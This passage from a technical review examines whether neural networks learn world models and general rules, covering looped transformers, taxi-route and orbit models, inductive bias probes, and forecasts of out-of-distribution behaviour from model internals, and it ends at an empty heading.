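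Looped networks can also follow longer chains than they saw in training. One network that used eight passes and trained on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of 19, but only with extra passes at test time. In another experiment, a network needed more than 1.3 million training updates to master chains of four, then very few more to extend to chains of 19. We would expect this if the network had learned one reusable step. But beyond a certain number of passes, the network favoured the right answer less strongly, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

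*DiscoLoop* (2026) feeds the embedding of a discrete token from each pass into the next, along with the usual continuous activations. This led to faster learning and better final accuracy on two-hop questions than looping alone.

Looping a network doesn't guarantee that it learns a general procedure. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) had networks find the value of every variable in a set of linked equations, with all arithmetic modulo 23. An equation might define one variable as the sum of two others. Looped networks trained only on the final values failed on all but small problems, even within the training range. Ordinary transformers that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect on problems of up to 32 variables, the largest in training, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond about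 40.

The most successful design combined looping with three additions. The network was trained to produce the correct intermediate values after each pass, to convert its activations to discrete symbols between passes, and to correct deliberately inserted errors. It solved problems with 128 variables almost perfectly. Without the discrete symbols, accuracy declined gradually on larger problems, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to small errors building up from pass to pass. The designers supplied much of the abstraction by choosing the symbols and specifying the order of the calculation, so this is evidence more about which representations support extrapolation than about which ones training finds by itself.

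### Whether changing the data weakens the test

Adding training data can make a test easier without making the network more general. When Lake and Baroni added compound "jump" commands to their training set, the remaining compounds became less novel. Venuto and Venuto largely avoid this problem because their isolated facts never appear in a two-hop training example, so the network still has to combine them for the first time. But the network has already seen these facts in the second position, so the result shows that it can chain facts it has met in both positions, not that it can chain any facts it has learned. The partial success when only some isolated facts appeared in second position fits this narrower reading.

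The looped networks passed the original test with the original data, so they provide better evidence of a single store of facts that works at either hop. Their designers knew that the task repeats one operation and built in the reuse. This makes no difference when predicting whether such a network will handle isolated facts, but it matters when asking whether varied data alone would lead a network to the same solution. For two-hop questions, results from ordinary transformers suggest that it would not, unless the data cover each fact in each role.

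### From small networks to pretrained models

Pretrained language models show some of the same structure. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers completed the chain. Many failures occurred when the first hop finished too late. Researchers could correct some of them by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, which let the model use its lower layers again. Venuto and Venuto report that this recovered the right answer in up to 66% of previously failed questions. A model whose facts were equally available at every depth should gain much less from this intervention.

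Other evidence suggests that pretrained models often don't chain facts. Pan and colleagues report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed questions that a model could answer by associating the first entity directly with the answer. Lin and colleagues found a similar association after fine-tuning language models on single facts. They used prompts that left out the middle relation, such as asking for the city where a novel "was born" without mentioning its author. For two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer through fine-tuning, the models also gave the author's birthplace a higher probability when they saw these defective prompts.

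The training data of large models differ from the artificial worlds in ways that could help or hurt transfer. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that natural text often contains too few combinations per fact for a model to move from memorising to chaining. But pretraining text also includes a lot of copying and restating, which may serve as an identity bridge. Long documents mention related facts close together, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this can replace explicit two-hop examples.

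The ABA experiments also carry over only in part, because the networks that Li and Webb trained developed symbol abstraction heads but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in Llama-3.1 70B. Instead, the networks applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations at the last position until the right token was in place to become the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only when training includes a wider range of rules, or prompts that make it less clear which rule applies.

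The two-hop failures in ordinary transformers all occur when the model answers in a single pass, without written steps. If the model first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle", the name is in its text, and it can look up her birth year in its lower layers as it would any single fact. The same model may therefore fail on a pair of isolated facts when it has to answer at once, but succeed when it can write out the first hop.

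## Testing a world model by adapting it to new tasks

The two-hop experiments tested networks on new questions of a kind they had been trained on. Researchers can also change the task while keeping the underlying facts the same. Someone who knows a city's street map can use it to plan a route, get around a closed road or judge which of two cafés is nearer. If a sequence model has learned a world model, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the state of that world. The theorems on agents do not establish whether next-item prediction leads to such a model.

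### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. The models' top prediction was almost always a legal turn, but this is weaker evidence of an accurate world model than it seems. In a game like Connect Four with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, a model that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

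The researchers compared how models continued pairs of different routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model that tracks the taxi's location should allow the same continuations after both routes. The best model, trained on random walks, did so only about half the time. When the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with random legal detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 74%. A map reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions, and the researchers concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map.

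That conclusion now looks wrong for this model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations that the taxi was there. When they edited the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, the model chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they wrote in a random intersection.

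The model's main problem is that it sometimes loses track of its location. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of activation space, so they overlap. Training includes very few long rides that are still far from their destination. On these rides, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct signal after every move, success on the hardest detours rose only from 63% to 72%. The original conclusion better describes the models trained on shortest paths. In one of them, only 13% of intersections met the same 90% standard.

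Changing the training objective can also reduce such errors. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It completed 95% of routes with random detours, compared with 85% for a transformer with ordinary training.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model learns new tasks instead of how well it performs its original task. The paper calls its method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations as other probes do.

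One of their examples is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The input is a list of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the counter's final position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune (further train) the pretrained model on 100 labelled lists. They record its predictions for other lists, then start again from the pretrained model with new random labels, 100 times in all. A model that has learned to track position should give the same prediction for all lists that end in the same place.

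Two scores measure this:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the true state for input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it tells apart inputs with different states. Random labels for two positions agree half the time, so even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of 0.5. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

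The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The table shows what three imaginary learners predict for these three lists, in that order.

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Learner that goes by position | Learner that goes by last move | Learner that goes by legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
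| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Equal states treated alike (rescaled) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different states told apart (rescaled) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second learner's examples of position 2 all ended with a left move, and its examples of position 3 all ended with a right move. The third learner can't distinguish the two positions because both allow every move, so here it follows the label of position 2. The method needs both scores because this learner gets a perfect score for treating equal states alike, even though it can't distinguish these two different ones.

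When the state varies continuously, the test measures how similar the predictions for two inputs are across many datasets. It compares this similarity with that of an oracle's predictions, where the oracle is a simple learner that receives the true state.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the positions of the planets and the star as sequences of coordinates. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

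In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

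$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For the eight planets of our own solar system, the model saw the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five formulas, including

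$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$$

Neither contains the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle.

Five random samples of one fine-tuned transformer's predictions on one test set yielded five unrelated formulas. This probably means that no short formula fits the model's predictions. Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, because all five samples come from a model that computes a single function.

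The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. The oracle is given each planet's mass, which the transformer can't work out from the positions because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The missing masses don't explain the poor result for our solar system, because there the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit, which cancels the masses. A variant with two bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal both masses, also failed to produce Newton's law.

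### Grouping states by their legal moves

On the line with five positions, the pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the line grew from two positions to five, even though every model's top prediction was always a legal move.

In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer fine-tuned the same way from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped by this measure. This is surprising because probes can recover the board from such models almost perfectly.

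Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five architectures they tested scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line. The researchers also fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

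A model that groups states this way can still represent the current state accurately. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model tended to give similar vectors to intersections with the same legal moves, but still distinguished individual intersections. The grouping even made the model more reliable, because confusing two intersections with the same legal moves can't make the next move illegal.

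The random labels may also make the Othello test too severe. A network that represents each square separately will tend to give similar answers for two boards that differ by one disc, which is sensible for most tasks. Random labels make the correct answers for those boards unrelated, so a network could represent the board accurately and still score low on telling boards apart.

### Whether the scores predict later performance

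If the probe measures something useful, models with higher scores should do better on realistic new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello models on three such tasks, including predicting whether the board has more black or white discs. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report that its correlations with task accuracy were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They conclude that models with better scores transfer better.

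These correlations are unsigned. Recalculating them from the published scores for all ten models (five architectures, each with and without pretraining) gives almost exactly the same sizes, but the correlations are negative. The main cause is an untrained recurrent network whose D-IB of 0.99 makes the ratio very large, although the network did badly on all three tasks. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8, so the evidence supports it more than the combined score.

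The problem is clearest in the transformer, where pretraining did not improve probe scores in Othello but raised accuracy on the disc-counting task from 75% to 96%. The inductive bias probe must have missed something in the pretrained model that was useful for a task about the board.

Ordinary probes have predicted later learning better in at least one case. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, the accuracy of a probe for the cube's state strongly predicted how much a model gained from later reinforcement learning (training with rewards).

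### Three changes to the orbit model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit model's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Every token starts training with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring intervals are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. The model has to learn from the data which intervals are close together.

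The model learned only a rough spatial map. Liu and colleagues found the direction in the token vectors that best matched the true coordinate, and it explained 86% of the coordinate's variation ($R^2 \approx 0.86$). Points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The researchers argue that a model with such a poor map can't compute the force, because the force depends on distance.

To find out what makes a good map, they trained small transformers on points from sine waves and varied the number of training tokens $D$ and the vocabulary size $V$. The shortfall from a perfect map followed

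$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

With 10,000 training tokens, the formula gives an $R^2$ of about 0.99 for 128 intervals and 0.87 for 1,024. Doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

However, the formula can't explain the original result, because it predicts an almost perfect map for 7,000 intervals and 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that improvement slowed sharply in larger experiments, so the formula fails somewhere outside the range they fitted. Fewer intervals gave much better maps, but dividing the original 100 astronomical units into 128 intervals would make each one 0.78 units wide, most of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

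Their next step was to drop the tokens and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes nearby points similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. The difficulty is that a model generating an orbit uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training:

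$$\tilde r_j=\vec r_j+\sigma\,\vec\epsilon_j \qquad\qquad L=\sum_i \big\|f_\theta(\tilde r_0,\dots,\tilde r_i)-\vec r_{i+1}\big\|^2$$

Here $\vec r_j$ is the true position at step $j$, $\vec\epsilon_j$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets the noise strength, and $\tilde r_j$ is the resulting noisy position. $L$ is the loss, and $f_\theta$ is the transformer. The transformer has to predict the true next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, so it learns to correct errors. With a well-chosen noise level, numerical inputs beat the best choice of tokens at every amount of data tested.

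The improved model still did not represent forces precisely. When it was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but they recovered the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. The model seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, similar to how Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with gravity.

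The last change was to let the model see only two positions. Force then became readable with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the ellipse with only about 0.9. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for the next position,

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps. If a coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10, constant velocity would take it to 1.20. If it actually reaches 1.19, gravity accounts for the missing 0.01. Two positions supply everything in the formula except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

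### Kepler's ellipses as an abstraction

The shape of an ellipse stays the same at every point of an orbit, so a state that represents it is as much an abstraction as one that represents force. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the related argument that Kepler understood the orbits better once he could derive the recorded positions from a compact geometric model. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, treat the ellipse model as a curve-fitter that lacks real understanding.

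The ellipse model is also a reasonable way to model the data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and generated each path by solving Kepler's equation, so the planets in their main experiment follow ellipses. Predicting such orbits better doesn't by itself favour a model based on forces over one based on ellipses. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the ellipse model predicted more accurately than the force model over long stretches, because it averages over many positions and is therefore less sensitive to noise.

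The two models should differ when the new data contain paths that aren't ellipses. If a second star bends a planet's path, a model that continues the old ellipse will be wrong, while one that computes forces might be right. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism could generalise to such cases. Even their force model would have to learn to add two forces, because all its training orbits had one star at the centre.

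### Whether the remedy builds in the answer

The three changes constrain the model much less than writing Newton's law into the network would, and the first two would suit many physical processes. The third comes closer to building in the law. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only position and velocity, and an accurate model with that limit almost has to compute something equivalent to acceleration.

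A scientist who didn't know the law could try many context lengths, but choosing the one with the lowest prediction error would favour the long context and hence the ellipse. The scientist would need some other reason, such as a preference for local rules, to choose the short one.

A context of two positions also works only because every star in these experiments had the same mass. In the original data, star masses varied tenfold. The model would need at least a third position there, because two are enough to work out a planet's velocity but not how strongly its star pulls on it. The experiments show that context length can determine which representation a transformer learns, but they don't provide a ready fix for the original model.

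### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

The inductive bias probe changes the model's weights, so the fine-tuning itself could cause a bad result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by repeating the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). A linear probe on the frozen model's activations predicted forces in 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation for the model's own force predictions was 0.05 after they fine-tuned the whole model and 0.65 after they retrained only the last layer. Fine-tuning had weakened the activations' link to speed and distance but left the link to mass intact.

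The fine-tuning data probably explain much of this damage. These data covered only our solar system, so the star's mass never changed, whereas it varied across the test orbits. Internò and colleagues say they trained their linear probes for other simulations on the broad pretraining data. If they did the same here, the frozen probe had the advantage of broader training data, which is separate from any effect of freezing the model. But narrow data cannot explain the strange force laws in the larger test by Vafa and colleagues, which used thousands of systems with different star masses.

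The high correlation also does not mean that the law of gravity was recovered. Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's predictions produced a $1/r^2$ term plus an extra term involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses by $1/r^2$. The linear probe shows that the activations contained information about force, but not that the model used it to predict orbits.

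Fine-tuning can also mislead by overstating what a network learned in pretraining. In a simulation of exploding stars, the pretrained networks predicted poorly, and a linear probe for energy had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably because the networks learned something new.

The evidence that fine-tuning destroyed the structure is weaker for Othello. When Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for treating equal boards alike fell only from 0.78 to 0.71, and its score for telling boards apart rose slightly. We'd expect a larger decline if the updates were steadily erasing the network's representation of the board. Even 10 steps could damage it somewhat, so a better check would keep the network frozen, train only a new output layer on the same random labels, and compare the scores with those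 from full fine-tuning.

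## Forecasting behaviour on new data from a model's internals

Researchers can leave a model unchanged to avoid the risk that fine-tuning alters what they are testing. They study its internals on familiar inputs, forecast how it will behave on unfamiliar ones, and then check the forecast. They may forecast which of a single model's answers will be wrong, or compare many models and forecast which have learned a particular rule.

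### Finding a variable inside the model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made forecasts for a single model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price, such as 7 dollars, lies between two others, such as 5 and 10 dollars. It answered 96% of these questions correctly, but only 91% when lira signs replaced the dollar signs, and 80% when the questions contained typos. The currency makes no difference to the answer, so changing it should not affect a model that reliably compares the numbers.

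Earlier research suggested that language models solve this task with two yes-or-no variables. One records whether the price is above the lower bound, the other whether it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes only if both hold. To locate these variables, Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in activation space carry a variable and patches only those. It runs the model on two questions, a base and a source, and changes the base's activation vector $h_b$ to

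$$h' = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the source's vector and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace. The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. For example, let the vectors have two entries, with $h_b = (1, 3)$ and $h_s = (5, 1)$, and let the subspace be the diagonal direction (1, 1). Then $h' = (2, 4)$. Its entries add up to 6, as in the source, and the second is still 2 more than the first, as in the base. If the network stored a variable in the sum of the entries, this swap would change that variable and nothing else.

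To find the right subspace, the researchers need to know what answer each swap should produce. Suppose the base item costs 3 dollars, the source item costs 7, and the range is 5 to 10 in both questions. The base answer is no, because 3 is below the lower bound. If the swap carries over only the fact that the price is above the lower bound, the model should say yes about the 3-dollar item, because its price is already below the upper bound. The search adjusts $R$ by gradient descent over about 10,000 pairs so that the model gives the expected answers as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy.

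### Two ways to predict errors

The first predictor, counterfactual simulation, uses the new question as the source. Suppose the model says yes to a question with a price in lira. If it used its usual mechanism, its state should represent the price as above the lower bound. The researchers write that state into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly, and count how often the model then gives the expected answer. If it does so for 14 of 16 questions, the score is 0.875. A low score predicts that the model's answer to the new question is wrong.

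The calculation is a forecast because it doesn't require the right answer to the new question. This also means it can't detect every kind of error. A model that misread the price clearly and consistently could still get a high score.

Value probing takes less compute, because it doesn't need an extra run for each familiar question. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace, using familiar questions that the model answered correctly. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "above the lower bound" a probability of 0.95, the model's answer is probably right. If it gives 0.55, the state lies near the boundary between the two values and the answer is more doubtful. Neither predictor needs examples of wrong answers, unlike an ordinary probe for correctness.

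### Results on five tasks

The other tasks were to find the name that appears only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues compared their predictors with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and with a probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for one change to each task, with the best variant shown for confidence and for counterfactual simulation.

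| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Country of a city, unusual examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

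Across ten such changes, counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight, and it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The price task shows that the predictor that scores best on familiar data can do worse on new data. The ordinary probe scored 0.96 with dollar signs and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91, but with lira signs the probe fell to 0.63 and the simulation to 0.86.

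A graded version of the city task gives similar evidence. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese examples, the model's accuracy was 89%, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.93. With Surinamese examples, accuracy was 72%, and the AUROC fell to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for the simulation.

However, value probing was often no better than the older methods. On exam questions in their original format, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79). Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share only their multiple-choice format, so the variable they located represents the chosen option and contains little information about how the model worked it out. For lira signs, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 when they extracted the yes or no from the model's text,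 but only 0.62 when they used the probabilities of its first tokens.

A probe's score depends on which activations it uses as well as on how it makes its prediction. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the causal variable's activations, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.81 on Chinese names and from 0.63 to 0.69 on lira signs. Both scores are still well below the simulation's, so using better activations explains only part of the simulation's advantage.

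### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both predictors on larger models. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then output a verdict on whether each was correct, and the researchers predicted which verdicts were right. The causal variable was the verdict itself.

For Qwen, the causal methods were more robust to a change of programming language. When the researchers fitted the predictors on one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another, value probing scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. Probes on random subspaces of the same size reached at most 0.61, so the small number of dimensions does not explain the gain. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. Every trained predictor for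 Qwen scored slightly below chance when the test moved from programming contests to practical tasks that use software libraries.

Even the gain for Qwen came mainly from recognising problems on which its verdicts were unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods performed about equally poorly, with AUROCs of about 0.62. They would therefore be more useful for deciding which problems need extra checks than for choosing the best of several programs.

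High interchange accuracy did not guarantee good forecasts. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace changed the verdict as expected more than 90% of the time, yet value probing in those layers forecast no better than it did with random subspaces. A subspace can control the verdict without containing information about whether the verdict is right. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in early layers of their model, where some variables had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

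Internals may also add little when a model's confidence is already a good guide. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares a simple measure on Qwen2-7B's activations with the model's own estimate that its answer was true. The two were about equally accurate on three standard question sets, where both scored above 0.9. Models often give confident wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. There, the model's estimate fell to 0.48, while the internal measure scored 0.93.

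### Two rules for brackets

Instead of predicting one model's errors, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted which rule each of 270 small transformers had learned. The models had to accept or reject strings of brackets. A counting rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The two rules disagree about this string:

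| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The total ends at 0, so the counting rule accepts the string, but the nesting rule rejects it because the total drops to −1 at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could reach perfect accuracy using either rule. The 270 models differed in their number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings that also satisfied both rules or neither. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

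The models' classifications of the new strings formed clusters. Models in one cluster accepted nearly every string, as the counting rule does, while those in another rejected most strings, as the nesting rule does. Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than falling on a continuum. This seems too strong for the nesting rule, since only 28 models rejected at least 90% of the new strings and only three rejected all of them. Many three-layer models fell between the two rules.

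### A leftover rule

The 18 models in a third cluster accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. This heuristic would have classified only about 75% of the training strings correctly, because half of the invalid ones also began with an opening bracket. These models must therefore have used something more accurate on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit that helped early in training but that the model later learned to suppress on familiar strings, though not on new ones. All 18 models that used the heuristic had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove weights that no longer help. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay used the counting rule instead. Many of the other one-layer models also seemed to pass through a first-bracket stage during training.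 This explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not isolate the circuit, but the behaviour shows that accuracy on familiar data can give no sign of the rule a model will use on new data.

### Attention heads that reveal the rule

To predict the rule from familiar strings, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end-of-string marker. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones, as at position 3 above. Some heads gave every violation more attention than every other position, or the reverse. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

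Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head, so its absence is less informative. The presence of a hierarchical head predicted the behaviour of held-out models with an AUROC of 0.85. General attention statistics, which did not take violations into account, did slightly better at 0.88.

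A forecast using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay did better still, at 0.95. The researchers therefore didn't need to look inside a model when they had already seen how similar models turned out. But for combinations of depth and weight decay missing from the fitting data, the forecast from settings fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the forecast from hierarchical heads still scored 0.73.

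### When removing a head strengthens the rule

There were two main types of hierarchical heads. Violation-detecting heads always attended more to violations. Sign-matching heads attended to violations if the last position was a violation, and to the other positions otherwise. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, so both may help models apply it.

To test this, Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. As expected, models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less closely. But models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Forcing even attention in one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

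This contrast appears only when the researchers sort heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations instead when given new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster can see, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The contrast is real, but it is less clear that it applies to the heads used for the forecasts.

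The ablations also show that testing a mechanism only on familiar data can be misleading. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often substantially changed verdicts on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Backup circuits may compensate for the flattened attention on familiar inputs but fail to do so on new ones.

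### Forming English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In every training sentence, these are the same word. But in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule wrongly moves "doesn't", while the second correctly moves "does".

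In 59 of the 79 models, an early head gave substantial attention to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these 59 mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 67% of all 79, as implied by the published figures. The head is therefore a fairly modest predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing its attention pattern changed the choice of auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average.

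The interpretation of this head is also doubtful, because its behaviour on familiar sentences doesn't show that it represents sentence structure. The main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in those sentences, so a head that attends to the first one would pass the same test. The head can still be a useful predictor.

### Whether a predictor has to be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most robust predictors, whereas Li and colleagues find useful predictors that do not cause the behaviour in the expected way. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups forecast different things. Li and colleagues predict how a model will generalise from whether it has a certain attention head. Since that is the same for every input, it can't be used to identify which of the model's answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues predict errors on individual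 inputs, which requires a feature that varies between inputs. If that feature merely accompanied correct answers on familiar data, a change in the input, such as a new currency sign, can easily break the connection.

Forecasting behaviour by comparing models requires only a trait that training tends to produce along with the rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is linked to a different response to painkillers and can help predict that response even if the hair itself has no effect on pain. Such forecasts may fail among models where the trait and the rule do not develop together, and Li and colleagues' forecasts were weaker for unfamiliar training settings.

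A causal test on familiar data might not have identified the bracket rule either. Suppose distributed alignment search found a subspace for "this string is valid". Both rules give the same verdict on every familiar string, so swapping that subspace's values between those strings would have the same expected results under either rule. To distinguish the rules, researchers would have to look for a more specific variable, such as one that records whether the running total ever fell below zero. High interchange accuracy supports a proposed mechanism only against alternatives that predict different results for the swaps.

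Causal methods need their own controls because they too can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Testing random subspaces, as Campos and colleagues did, is one such control. It distinguished a useful subspace in Qwen from several useless ones in gpt-oss.

### The gap to large models

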